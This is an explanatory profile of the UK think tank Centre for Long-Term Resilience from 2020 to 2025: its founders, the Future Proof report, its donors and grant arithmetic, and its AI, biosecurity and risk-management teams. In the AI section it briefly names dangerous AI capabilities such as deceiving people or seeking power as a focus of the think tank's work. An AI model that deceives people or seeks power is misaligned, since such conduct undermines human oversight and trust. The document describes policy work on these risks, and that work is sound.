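# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 2020 to 2025: founding, funding, staff and influence in Westminster

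## How the think tank was founded and what it set out to do

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that advises the UK government on extreme risks, chiefly from artificial intelligence and biology, and on how government manages risk. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, both former civil servants, founded it, and it first operated as Alpenglow. It is a different organisation from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity.

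CLTR works on what it calls "extreme risks". *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) defined these as high-impact threats with global reach, and included two kinds. A global catastrophic risk could bring heavy loss of life or value across the world; many research papers use the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough scale. An existential risk could cause human extinction or destroy humanity's potential beyond meaningful recovery. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can calculate the likelihood of one from past cases. Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who led the report with CLTR's two founders, puts the chance of one in the next hundred years at one in six, based on considered judgement. Nuclear war and extreme climate change also fit the definition of extreme risks, but CLTR leaves both outside its current focus. Its reason in 2021 was that AI and biosecurity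 received much less attention in policy circles.

In British policy, "Whitehall", named after the street where many ministries stand, means the government departments and the permanent civil service. "Westminster" means Parliament and the politics around it. Officials in Whitehall draft policy and advise ministers, who decide. MPs and peers in Westminster pass laws, question ministers and run inquiries through select committees. A think tank is a private research body, usually non-profit, that is outside both, has no right to a hearing and can influence policy only by persuasion. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a profile written for prospective donors, lists CLTR's work as advising senior officials, doing research that yields policy proposals, giving evidence to parliamentary committees and writing newspaper opinion pieces.

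### The founders

Mercer trained as a lawyer. According to his profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge University, he was next on the senior management team of a London public affairs consultancy, where his clients included the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. He then became head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, the ministry that ran British overseas aid until 2020. He was also a policy adviser and speechwriter in the Secretary of State's office there.

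According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Dannreuther had worked across seven government departments. Her most recent posts were as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, and as a policy and partnerships officer at Mercer's old department. While still an official, she co-founded the High Impact Policy Engine (HIPE), a grassroots network that used data and evidence to help civil servants do more good in their careers. The network still exists under another name, and the EA Forum's *Impactful Government Careers (organization)* describes its workshops, research and one-to-one coaching. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good. CLTR lists some of the movement's ideas among its inspirations.

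Neither founder's career included research on AI or pandemics. They knew how ministers and their staff take in ideas, but had to get the science from other people, and this division of labour shaped the organisation from the start. The Cambridge centre, where both held research affiliations, described CLTR as a non-profit connecting policymakers to leading academics.

### 2019, 2020 or 2021

Accounts of the founding give three different years, and there is something behind each of them.

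The company came first, incorporated on 11 November 2019 according to the company-data site Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*. Companies House's *Company Overview for ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED (12308171)*, the official register entry, shows Mercer as a director from that day, and he was then the only one. Alpenglow is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits. It has no shareholders, and its members promise to pay a fixed sum if it fails.

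Niel Bowerman, who had worked on AI policy at the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the company's board in February 2020, and the researchers Jade Leung and Cassidy Nelson followed in March. Dannreuther became a director only on 18 December 2020, thirteen months after incorporation. Companies House records don't show when she began work, but funders and the Cambridge centre both name her as a founder.

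The think tank changed its name from Alpenglow to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2021. In the first half of that year, the *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant recommendations for a few donors, still listed the grantee as Alpenglow Group Limited. The EA Infrastructure Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021), which covers a payout of 2 April, uses the new name with "previously named Alpenglow" beside it. The EA Forum had an entry for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience by 31 May. On 2 June Ord and colleagues published *Future Proof*, the think tank's first big public statement under the new name, and the next day an editor added the old name to the EA Forum entry.

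The company dates from 2019, the working organisation with a board from 2020, and the public think tank from 2021. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *About* page puts the founding "five years ago" but is undated, so it does not show which of these years is meant. The company is still called Alpenglow.

### The urgent and the important

The founders complained that policymakers focus on immediate political issues while long-term problems wait. "Prioritising the urgent over the important is a permanent feature of modern government," as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience puts it. Extreme risks are neglected more than most problems because a disaster is unlikely in any one year. A minister who funds preparation must spend the money now, and the benefit, if it ever comes, will probably fall to a successor. Ord and colleagues pointed to the cycle of "panic and neglect" in global health security,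 in which complacency can set in because the next major pandemic might be decades away.

Mercer registered the company weeks before the first reported cases of Covid-19, so the pandemic cannot have been the reason for founding it, but it did supply an example that every official had lived through. In the most recent National Risk Register, its public list of dangers, the government had estimated that an emerging infectious disease other than influenza might cause up to 100 deaths. Its pandemic plans were designed for influenza and did not include a lockdown. Ord and colleagues put the cost of the pandemic at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. That figure is based on the rise in the official deficit forecast for 2020/21, from £55 billion in March 2020 to £394 billion in November, so it measures extra government borrowing rather than the whole economic loss.

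They also thought the opportunity would pass, arguing that public will to prevent the next disaster would fade like an immune response. The government's timetable was a second reason to hurry, because advice given in mid-2021 could still influence several reviews and strategies. In the Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, published in March 2021, the government had promised a national resilience strategy within the year. An external review of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the classified ranking of the main risks facing the country, was under way. An AI strategy, a review of biological security and a Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departmental budgets, were also due.

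The programme had narrowed by then. The EA Infrastructure Fund described the original aim as bringing policymakers together with people who study the long-run future, and said the group had also looked a little at global development and animal welfare policy. An early version of the EA Forum entry still listed climate change as a current focus alongside AI and biosecurity. *Future Proof* kept AI and biosecurity and added systems for managing risk.

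### An adviser outside government

Britain already had people working on these dangers, mostly in universities, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Such centres can talk to government too. The Cambridge centre's *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, for example, set out the same concept of extreme risks for a House of Lords committee. But academic careers depend on publications, while officials drafting a strategy usually need text they can use by a deadline.

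Another route was through Parliament, where the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations was an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers. Sam Hilton, who contributed to *Future Proof*, wrote a chapter about the group for a book of essays that Cargill and John edited. Such groups can hold events, brief their members and get questions asked in the chamber, but they have no formal powers, and civil servants rather than the groups' members write risk plans.

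Mercer and Dannreuther positioned CLTR to work closely with those civil servants. It describes itself as independent and non-partisan, based in the heart of Whitehall, and as providing the "extra hands" that government needs. The arrangement suits two founders who knew the civil service from the inside, and it lets a small team respond quickly. It also has disadvantages. A think tank has no elected members and isn't part of a university, officials can ignore it without explanation, and someone else has to pay for the advice they get free. CLTR relied on the founders' Cambridge affiliations and the researchers on its board for academic standing. In its first years, it seems to have worked more as a Whitehall office for the two university centres than as a rival to them.

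### "Future Proof"

*Future Proof* has eleven named authors, ten of whom held a post or affiliation at one of the two centres. The lead authors were Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther. Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett, all of the Future of Humanity Institute, contributed the section on biosecurity. Jess Whittlestone of the Cambridge centre, Markus Anderljung of the Oxford institute's Centre for the Governance of AI, and Leung, by then at OpenAI, contributed the section on AI. Hilton, a research affiliate of the Cambridge centre, covered risk management, and Haydn Belfield, also of that centre, covered research funding. Nelson and Leung sat on CLTR's board at the time, and some of the contributors later joined its staff.

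Much of the content already existed as academic proposals. Ord had written a paper on reforming UK risk management, Nelson and Lewis had written one on a national biosecurity institute, and Hilton and Caroline Baylon had written one on the lessons of Covid-19. CLTR turned these into 19 recommendations for the next twelve months and costed about half of them for use in the Spending Review. Ord and colleagues also rated how much attention each area already received, using green for extensive, amber for limited and red for almost none.

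| Area and rating | Recommendations with a price | Recommendations without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity (amber/red) | One body responsible for all biological threats, £1m a year; a Biosecurity Leadership Council and liaison officer, £1m a year; a prize for clinical metagenomics, £3m once | Screening of all DNA synthesis and regulation of synthesis machines |
| AI (amber) | Tracking of AI progress, £600,000 a year; a scheme to bring technical experts into government, £1.5m a year; stress-testing of computer and AI systems, £200,000 a year | No AI in nuclear command and control; a new Ministry of Defence definition of lethal autonomous weapons |
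| Risk management (amber) | A revised NSRA, "three lines of defence" and a Chief Risk Officer, £8.3m a year; a standing red team, £800,000 a year; a Defence Software Safety Authority, £5m a year | International leadership on extreme risks; a lower Treasury discount rate; a study of the electrical grid's resilience |
| Research (green/amber) | Free computing power for AI safety and socially beneficial AI, £35m a year | More money for AI safety, applied biosecurity, and long-term forecasting and planning |

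Ord and colleagues' argument about AI went well beyond what they asked the government to do. They distinguished misuse, accidents and slow structural damage such as mass unemployment or concentrated power, and they warned that a human-level system without human values would be an extreme risk in itself. They cited a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median date for general human-level AI was 2040. Their five AI recommendations all concerned the state's own conduct: what it monitors, whom it hires, what it tests and which weapons it permits. None would have put a legal duty on the companies building the technology. The point about definitions mattered in practice because the Ministry of Defence called a system autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", a standard no weapon under development would have met.

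In biosecurity, Ord and colleagues asked for binding rules, since a gene synthesis machine can give an individual the means to make a dangerous pathogen. They wanted companies to screen DNA orders, with regulation to follow if voluntary screening left gaps. Metagenomic sequencing reads the DNA of every organism in a patient's sample and compares it with a database of known pathogens, at about £100 a sample, so a hospital could notice a new virus in its first few patients instead of months later. The £3 million metagenomics prize would go to the first team to build the missing software, which would turn the raw data into something a doctor could use. They wrote that prizes tend to be about ten times as cost-effective as ordinary research projects, but gave no source for the figure.

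The longest and most detailed part concerned risk management. The NSRA, they argued, tended to exclude future and low-probability risks, used an unclear notion of the "reasonable worst-case scenario", and lacked a proper test of how vulnerable the country was. (The government later lengthened its horizon from two years to five, a change to which Founders Pledge says CLTR contributed.) Their remedy was a structure that large companies use, the three lines of defence:

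- Units of two to six civil servants inside departments would own particular risks from day to day. A unit in the business and energy department might look after the electrical grid.
- A Chief Risk Officer, at the head of a new Office of Risk Management, would assign each risk to a minister and check the minister's plans.
- A National Extreme Risks Institute, accountable to Parliament and ideally living off an endowment that no Spending Review could cut, would audit the whole system from outside.

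Ord and colleagues conceded that new bodies could create new silos, and proposed an oversight committee to join the three parts. Their main reply was that government's problem was less one of coordination than of accountability, because with no single person responsible for risk management, day-to-day business kept taking priority over it. They also offered a cheaper fallback, in which the National Audit Office would take on the auditing role without the institute's specialist knowledge. Their preferred institute would have done much of what CLTR was trying to do, but with the official standing and security clearances that CLTR lacked.

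The proposal on discounting was the most technical and possibly the most far-reaching. When the Treasury compares costs and benefits at different dates, it discounts future ones by 3.5% a year, so £1 million of damage in thirty years counts as roughly £356,000 today. Part of that rate reflects a preference for the present over the future. The proposal was to set that part to zero and let the overall rate fall faster over long periods, which would make prevention look better in every appraisal that used the Treasury's guidance.

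The annual items with stated costs add up to £53.4 million, about two-thirds of it for the computing pool, and the prize adds £3 million. This is consistent with what *Future Proof* claims, that investment "in the tens of millions" could achieve a great deal. The total is a minimum, because nine of the 19 recommendations, including the open-ended requests for research money, have no figure.

The launch drew support from politicians of several parties, including the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne, the former Conservative minister Oliver Letwin and the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021), published the same week, recommended the report to leaders around the world and introduced it as Ord's project. A week after the report's release, Mercer, Dannreuther and Lewis discussed it on Clifford's podcast episode *Future Proof*, in a conversation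 mostly about biosecurity.

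## Who paid for it, how much and through whom

Two donors account for about four-fifths of CLTR's publicly recorded funding: Jaan Tallinn, the programmer who co-founded Skype, and Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Tallinn gives mainly on the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF also recommended a grant to CLTR from the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety non-profit that Tallinn helped to found.

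The table lists grants whose amounts are known. Most figures come from the funders' own announcements. Those for the private foundation and the Powoki Foundation come from an EA Forum summary of CLTR's 2022 annual report. CLTR may spend "general support" grants on any of its work. A receiving charity accepts a grant and passes it on to the intended organisation.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Receiving charity | Purpose |
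| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 | Not stated | Improving the UK's resilience to existential and global catastrophic risks |
| 2021, first half | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $1,013,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism | General support |
| 2021, second half | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $885,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism | General support |
| 2022, first half | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $908,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism | General support |
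| 2022 annual report | Unnamed private foundation | Over £1 million | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2022 annual report | Powoki Foundation | $100,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2023, second half | Future of Life Institute, through SFF | $769,000 | Founders Pledge | General support |
| 2023, second half | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $577,000 | Founders Pledge | General support |
| 2023, second half | Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $226,500 | Founders Pledge | General support |
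| 2024 | Emerging Challenges Fund | $150,000 | Not stated | Advice on biosecurity and AI policy |
| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years, plus a match of up to £3 million | Not stated | General support |
| 2024, second half | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $1,083,000 | Founders Pledge | General support |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $565,000, of which $38,000 is conditional | Founders Pledge | General support |

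The first of these grants came nearly seventeen months after Mercer registered the company. Some records list it as $300,000, but the EA Infrastructure Fund reported a preliminary grant of $100,000. The fund planned to consider a larger grant in its next round if CLTR still had a funding gap. CLTR may well no longer have needed one, because SFF's first recommendation was ten times the $100,000 grant. In June 2022, the EA Forum's total for the fund's grants to CLTR was still $100,000.

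The fund thought CLTR had built good relationships with researchers and policymakers, and expected the first concrete results. Its main doubt was whether research on the long-run future would produce enough specific policy recommendations for CLTR to take to government. *Future Proof*, which made 19 recommendations, came out two months after the payout.

### How SFF arrives at a sum

Tallinn does not choose the grants alone. For each round SFF assembles a panel of "recommenders", five or six people in the rounds up to 2023 and twelve in 2024 and 2025, and software turns their judgements into a sum for each applicant. SFF calls this the "S-Process", for "Simulation Process", because panel and donor can simulate many ways of delegating the decision before they settle on one. The fullest description, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), has these steps:

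1. Each recommender gives every application a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant already has a given amount. A typical curve falls, since a think tank's first $200,000 might pay for its core staff and its second million for something less urgent.
2. An algorithm goes round the recommenders in turn. At each turn it allots money to the applicants whose next dollar that recommender values most.
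3. The recommenders vote on which applications to discuss, argue about them and revise their curves. They can keep doing so until the end of the last meeting.
4. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, which determine how far to defer to each one.
5. The donor makes any final adjustments and settles on the intended grants.

One enthusiastic recommender can be enough to secure a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In a hypothetical round, two recommenders each direct $1 million. One would give CLTR $600,000 before funding anything else, and the other would give it nothing. CLTR would receive $600,000, whereas a committee that required a majority would have rejected it. The fund designed its process to favour such outcomes, and it warns that its recommendations do not represent the panel's average opinion.

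CLTR's later results suggest that it had a few strong supporters on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) panel. In 2024 SFF divided the panel into a Main Track of six people and two smaller tracks, called Fairness and Freedom. It also added a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated panel member whose curves are the average of everyone's. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) attributes $1,037,000 of CLTR's $1,083,000 to the Main Track, almost 9% of everything that track recommended. The simulated member allotted CLTR $28,000, under 2% of everything it recommended. In 2025 it allotted CLTR nothing, but SFF still recommended $565,000, according to *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The algorithm would also produce this pattern to some extent, because once other recommenders have met most of an applicant's needs, the applicant's next dollar is worth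 less on the average curve too.

Nobody on the panels seems to have objected strongly to the grants. In the first round of 2021, any recommender could veto the panel's public endorsement of a grant, and Alpenglow's grant stayed on the list as the third largest. In later rounds, SFF put an asterisk beside grants that a recommender wanted to disown publicly, and CLTR's entries have none.

SFF's lists show what donors intend to give and don't prove that they gave it. A grant can fall through if the donor finds it too difficult or time-consuming to complete, and donors can depart from the panel's results. The Future of Life Institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (2023) likewise lists the institute's $769,000 as an "amount recommended". According to the EA Forum, CLTR had "received" over $2.8 million through SFF by June 2022, but that figure is the sum of the first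 three recommendations, so it doesn't independently confirm that the money was paid.

### Advances, and the real figure for 2023

The best evidence of payment is for SFF's advances, which it calls speculation grants and makes before the panel has finished. If the panel recommends more than the advance, SFF deducts the advance from the grant, and if it recommends less, the applicant keeps the advance and gets nothing further (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022).

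This rule changes the total for 2023. The panel recommended $829,000 for CLTR, with $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $60,000 from Tallinn. But CLTR already had an advance of $577,000, which replaced the $60,000. Tallinn gave another $226,500 through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that ran at the same time with its own recommenders. The intended total was therefore $1,572,500, nearly double what the panel recommended.

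SFF's reported total supports the higher figure. SFF said that advances, together with one direct gift from Tallinn to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, exceeded the panel's recommendations by $2.51 million across the round. The excesses for individual grantees add up to that total only if CLTR's is $517,000, the difference between its advance and the $60,000.

CLTR's 2024 advance of $110,000 was smaller than the recommendation, so the $1,083,000 already includes it. The 2025 figure includes an advance of $40,000 and a pledge of $38,000, which Tallinn would pay only to match, dollar for dollar, money CLTR raised from other donors by 30 September 2026. That leaves $527,000 without conditions.

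The Center on Long-Term Risk, a separate charity with a similar name, appears in some of the same rounds, with $1,218,000 in the second half of 2021 and $200,000 in 2025. Any total for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience should exclude these sums.

### The charities in between

Tallinn's money reached Alpenglow, the company behind CLTR, through two charities. Until 2022 it went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement of that name, and from 2023 through Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. SFF's lists usually name an established charity as its own receiving charity, and name a separate one for projects and companies without charitable status. Donors often get tax relief only on gifts to charities, and a charity can fund a company such as Alpenglow if the money is used for charitable purposes.

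The arrangement makes the money harder to follow because each payment belongs in a different set of accounts. SFF publishes the recommendation, the donor pays the charity, and the charity pays the company. A reader who looked only at CLTR's list of funders could mistake the Centre for Effective Altruism for a large donor when it was passing on Tallinn's money.

Founders Pledge recommended CLTR to donors in an August 2023 profile and receives SFF money on CLTR's behalf. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also lists CLTR among the organisations its donors have supported but does not give an amount. Founders Pledge's favourable view of CLTR may be well founded, but it is not independent.

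### Open Philanthropy's £4 million

The largest single award dates from August 2024 and became public that October. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* describes a grant of £4 million over three years, worth $5,119,246 at the time, and a promise to match CLTR's other fundraising pound for pound, up to a further £3 million. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists the same grant in its own entry, also titled *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*.

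Spread evenly, the guaranteed part is about £1.3 million a year. The match makes the total depend on what CLTR can raise elsewhere:

| CLTR raises from others | Open Philanthropy's match | Total including the £4 million | Open Philanthropy's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nothing | £4 million | 100% |
| £1 million | £1 million | £6 million | 83% |
| £3 million | £3 million | £10 million | 70% |
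| £7 million | £3 million | £14 million | 50% |

A match of this kind rewards CLTR for finding new donors, but while it lasts, Open Philanthropy matches every new pound they give. If CLTR raised just enough to earn the whole match, £7 million of the £10 million would still come from Open Philanthropy. To bring that share down to half, CLTR would have to raise £7 million in total from other donors.

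There is no public record of how much of the match CLTR has raised. Open Philanthropy gives no running total or deadline and does not specify which gifts count. Tallinn's 2024 and 2025 grants total $1,648,000, or roughly £1.3 million at the original award's exchange rate. If they qualified, they alone would have secured more than two-fifths of the match. If only donors new to CLTR counted, the published grants would have secured very little of it.

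### Adding it up

The grants in the table total about $12.8 million, excluding Open Philanthropy's match. This counts the unnamed private foundation's grant at its minimum of £1 million and converts sterling at the same rate as before. Tallinn accounts for $5.26 million, or 41%, and Open Philanthropy for 40%. The unnamed foundation provided about 10% and the Future of Life Institute 6%. The EA Infrastructure Fund, the Powoki Foundation and the Emerging Challenges Fund together account for less than 3%. Before Open Philanthropy's award, Tallinn's share was about three-fifths.

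These are promises made over five years, some for spending as late as 2027, so they don't show annual income. Audited accounts would normally provide a check, but British law lets a small company leave its profit and loss account out of its public filings. The EA Forum's summary of CLTR's 2022 annual report mentions two donors, naming only one, and gives no total. In the notice it published with the next report in November 2024, copied in Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report*, CLTR thanked its "funding partners" but gave no figure for income. The $12.8 million is therefore an estimate of what donors set aside for CLTR. CLTR could have received less, if some grants fell through, or more, if the match and Founders Pledge's donors brought in a lot.

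### Few donors, few conditions

Nearly all of the money with a stated purpose is general support, which doesn't commit staff to a topic and deliverables agreed months earlier, as a project grant would. CLTR is therefore free to drop a line of work when a minister loses interest in it, or to put three people on a consultation that closes in a fortnight. The donor has no contractual say over what a paper concludes.

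Donors decide whether to give again. CLTR went through six SFF rounds in five years, and the totals per round, including Lightspeed, ranged from $565,000 to $1,572,500. SFF was one of CLTR's two main sources of money, and in 2025 a handful of recommenders cut its recommended funding to about half the previous year's, although the round as a whole grew from $19 million to $34 million. Open Philanthropy's award may explain the cut, since an applicant with £4 million in hand has less need for more money.

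The donors also have similar priorities. Open Philanthropy classified its grant under AI risk and biosecurity, CLTR's two main concerns. When CLTR narrowed its programme early on, it moved closer to what its largest funders pay for, but the founders had their own reasons for the choice, and no published record shows a donor asking for it. The unnamed foundation is the exception among the larger donors, as it focuses mainly on impact investing, social responsibility and grants that benefit low and middle-income countries, according to the EA Forum.

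CLTR's funding is somewhat less varied than it appears, given where its smaller funders get their own money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists Tallinn's grants in the second half of 2021, including $699,000 for the EA Infrastructure Fund, one of CLTR's first backers. In 2024 he was due to give $522,000 to Longview Philanthropy, which runs the Emerging Challenges Fund. He also supported related organisations. The round that gave Alpenglow its first $1,013,000 included recommendations of $145,000 for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and $171,000 for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. If CLTR, a Cambridge academic and a parliamentary group all urge an official to adopt the same measure, the official may be hearing from three organisations that share a donor.

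Other think tanks have made different funding choices. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, publishes a list of its donors and says their diversity keeps it independent. Yet its top funders include the British foreign ministry, part of a government whose policies it studies. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, started more like CLTR, with money from two foundations. CFG's *Funding principles* rule out money from political parties and primary funding from governments or companies, and promise a wider mix of donors.

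CLTR describes itself as independent and non-partisan. The table of known grants lists none from a government department, political party or AI company, the interests that most often compromise policy advice. CLTR is less independent of its donors. Losing either Tallinn or Open Philanthropy would probably force it to cut staff or find a replacement quickly, and the most likely replacements share much of their outlook.

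Both donors have tried to reduce this dependence. SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025 partly to make its grantees more independent, and its algorithm favoured applicants who accepted them. CLTR took only 7% of its recommended funding as matching pledges, while the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford, took 92%. Open Philanthropy's three-year grant ends around August 2027. In spring 2026 CLTR advertised for a contractor to write "strategic" proposals, which suggests it was already looking for its next large grant.

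## How the staff grew into three policy teams

Mercer and Dannreuther had no full-time colleagues until the end of 2021. SFF's first large grant made hiring possible. CLTR said in a job advert with a September deadline, *Head of Risk Management Policy* (2021), that it had "just secured the funding" for full-time staff. It expected to grow to six people by hiring three heads of policy, for AI, biosecurity and risk management, and someone to run operations.

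The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) made its first two hires in December 2021, according to its *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team* (2021). Gabriella Overödder, a former executive director of Effective Altruism Sweden, started immediately as operations manager and strategy adviser. Jess Whittlestone, who had contributed to *Future Proof*, joined in March 2022 as Head of AI Policy. CLTR appointed James Ginns to lead risk management in April, then Sophie Rose to lead biosecurity, which brought the team to six. CLTR had wanted to reach that size by the summer of 2022. Rose's announcement is undated, but all three policy units had published proposals by 22 September, so if CLTR missed its target, it was not by long.

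| Date | People | What the number covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2021 | 2 | The founders |
| End of December 2021 | 3 | The founders and Overödder |
| Year to November 2023 | 8 | Employees in the company's accounts |
| August 2023 | 9 | Founders Pledge's count of the team |
| Between February and November 2024 | 11 | Staff on CLTR's website, without the two outside directors |
| Year to November 2024 | 15 | Employees in the company's accounts |
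| May 2025 | 17 | CLTR's own count of its team |

In August 2023 Founders Pledge told donors that CLTR planned to grow from nine people to fifteen by 2025. CLTR met that target, with 15 employees in the year to 30 November 2024, up from 8 the year before, according to Endole's summary of its accounts. British companies report an average for the year, so the year-end number could have been higher. Mercer's letter to applicants in CLTR's *Appointment of Director of Operations* (2025) gives a count of 17, which may include some of the contractors mentioned in the same brief.

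The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's undated *Our Team* page lists eleven staff, and its list of directors matches the board only between 5 February and 20 November 2024. CLTR averaged fifteen staff that year, which suggests that the page was incomplete or that CLTR hired quickly after posting it. The page is still the best guide to how CLTR divided its staff. Three people worked on AI, two on biosecurity and one on risk management. The other five were the two founders, Overödder, an operations manager and an executive assistant.

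### What a post costs

Open Philanthropy's £4 million, spread evenly over three years and fifteen posts, comes to about £89,000 a post each year. In spring 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advertised for an AI Policy Manager or Senior AI Policy Manager at £65,388 to £93,723. Adding employer's national insurance, the full 7% pension contribution, a £5,000 wellbeing allowance and a £3,000 training budget to the lowest salary brings the total to roughly £88,000. Without other income, the grant would therefore cover fifteen policy managers at the bottom of the scale, with almost nothing left for rent, events or more senior staff.

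CLTR spends far more than this. Its annual budget in May 2025 was £3.5 million, or about £206,000 for each of the 17 people, which also covers contractors, the Westminster office and other costs. The guaranteed part of Open Philanthropy's grant would cover 38% of that budget. CLTR also had £3.84 million in the bank at the end of November 2024, enough for thirteen months at the 2025 rate, so losing a donor would not have stopped salaries immediately.

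### AI

Whittlestone had been deputy director of a Cambridge research programme on AI and its governance. Her doctorate is in behavioural science and her first degree in mathematics and philosophy. By 2024 two policy managers, Ben Robinson and Tommy Shaffer Shane, worked in her unit. The unit covers deliberate misuse of AI, the use of AI in high-stakes settings such as defence, and dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people or seeking power.

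The unit's early publications were mostly replies to official consultations, including one on computing power in August 2022 and one on AI regulation that September. In August 2023, CLTR and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) jointly published a bigger piece of work, a guide for policymakers called *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*. The partnership gave CLTR, a small think tank, a co-publisher that officials already knew. CETaS is part of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, whose defence and security programme supported the research.

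One example of how the unit works is its evidence to the Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons committee that examines public spending, for an inquiry into the government's own use of AI. According to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Work* page for spring 2024, the unit recommended that government clarify who is responsible for what and introduce incident reporting. In incident reporting, the people who run a system tell a central body when it causes harm or nearly does, so that the body can spot faults that recur in different places. Aviation has used the method for decades. Officials can adopt it without taking a view on how dangerous future AI will be, which probably helps the idea in Whitehall. The unit was developing further proposals on incident reporting at the time, and still listed incident preparedness among its focus areas in 2025.

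### Biosecurity

Rose, the first biosecurity lead, trained in infectious disease epidemiology and had been a research fellow at Johns Hopkins University. She also co-founded 1Day Sooner, a non-profit for people who want to take part in high-impact medical studies, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *CLTR appoints Sophie Rose to lead its biosecurity policy work*. Nearly 40,000 people had told 1Day Sooner they were interested in a Covid-19 challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

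Cassidy Nelson then became head of the unit, and Rose stayed on as her senior colleague. Nelson is a doctor who had co-led the biosecurity team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the centre's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*. The announcement is undated, but Companies House records show that she left the centre's board on 5 May 2023, probably around the time she joined the staff. The unit later took on Richard Moulange as a fellow on AI and biosecurity. He was a doctoral student in biomedical machine learning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Richard Moulange*, so he could assess AI models that biologists and policy specialists would struggle to judge.

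The unit also published a report in his field in March 2024, on how government should deal with the misuse of AI-enabled biological tools. Scientists can use these tools, which are models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences or protein structures, to design new molecules. The unit recommended risk assessments over evaluations, which test what a particular model can do. A risk assessment is broader and covers who could misuse a kind of tool, how much harm they could do and how likely it is. This approach is attractive when there are many tools and a realistic test might mean making something dangerous, but it relies more on expert judgement, so two careful assessors could reach different answers.

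The unit had earlier written about screening DNA orders and submitted evidence to the public inquiry into Covid-19. Its agenda kept growing, and in December 2025 CLTR advertised for two biosecurity managers and an associate or deputy director. The *Biosecurity Policy Manager* advert listed eight priority areas, from protective equipment to working out who was behind an attack.

### Risk management, and the end of climate work

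*Future Proof* had urged the government to appoint a Chief Risk Officer. CLTR hired James Ginns to head its own risk management unit. Ginns had been Chief Risk Officer at the airline Cathay Pacific, according to CLTR's *CLTR appoints James Ginns as Head of Risk Management Policy*.

CLTR gave the subject its own post because the founders' main complaint was about how government handles severe risks in general, and neither its AI specialist nor its biosecurity specialist would have been responsible for that. The job also meant dealing with different officials, since the Cabinet Office runs the national risk assessment while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is responsible for AI policy. The 2021 advert also asked for different expertise, namely knowledge of corporate risk management, red-teaming (having people attack a plan to find its weaknesses) and the Treasury's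 discount rates. CLTR clearly wanted a persuader at least as much as a researcher, since the advert split the job into 55% advocacy, 40% policy development and 5% strategy for CLTR as a whole.

In practice the units overlap. In the spring of 2024 Ginns's unit, with contributions from the other two, sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks. It also worked with the AI unit on a brief for DSIT about how companies developing the most advanced AI should govern their risks.

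The unit took its usual approach when the government published its Resilience Framework on 19 December 2022. Two days later, in *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, Ginns and Dannreuther (2022) compared it with what ministers had promised in 2021: the Integrated Review's commitment to prepare for unlikely catastrophes, and Cabinet Office minister Penny Mordaunt's July plan for a full strategy. They welcomed the Framework as a first step. The unit's central recommendation remained the three lines of defence from *Future Proof*. In March 2024 Ginns again urged central government to follow the lead of big business, in a *New Statesman* article titled *How to turn the UK into "resilient Britain"*.

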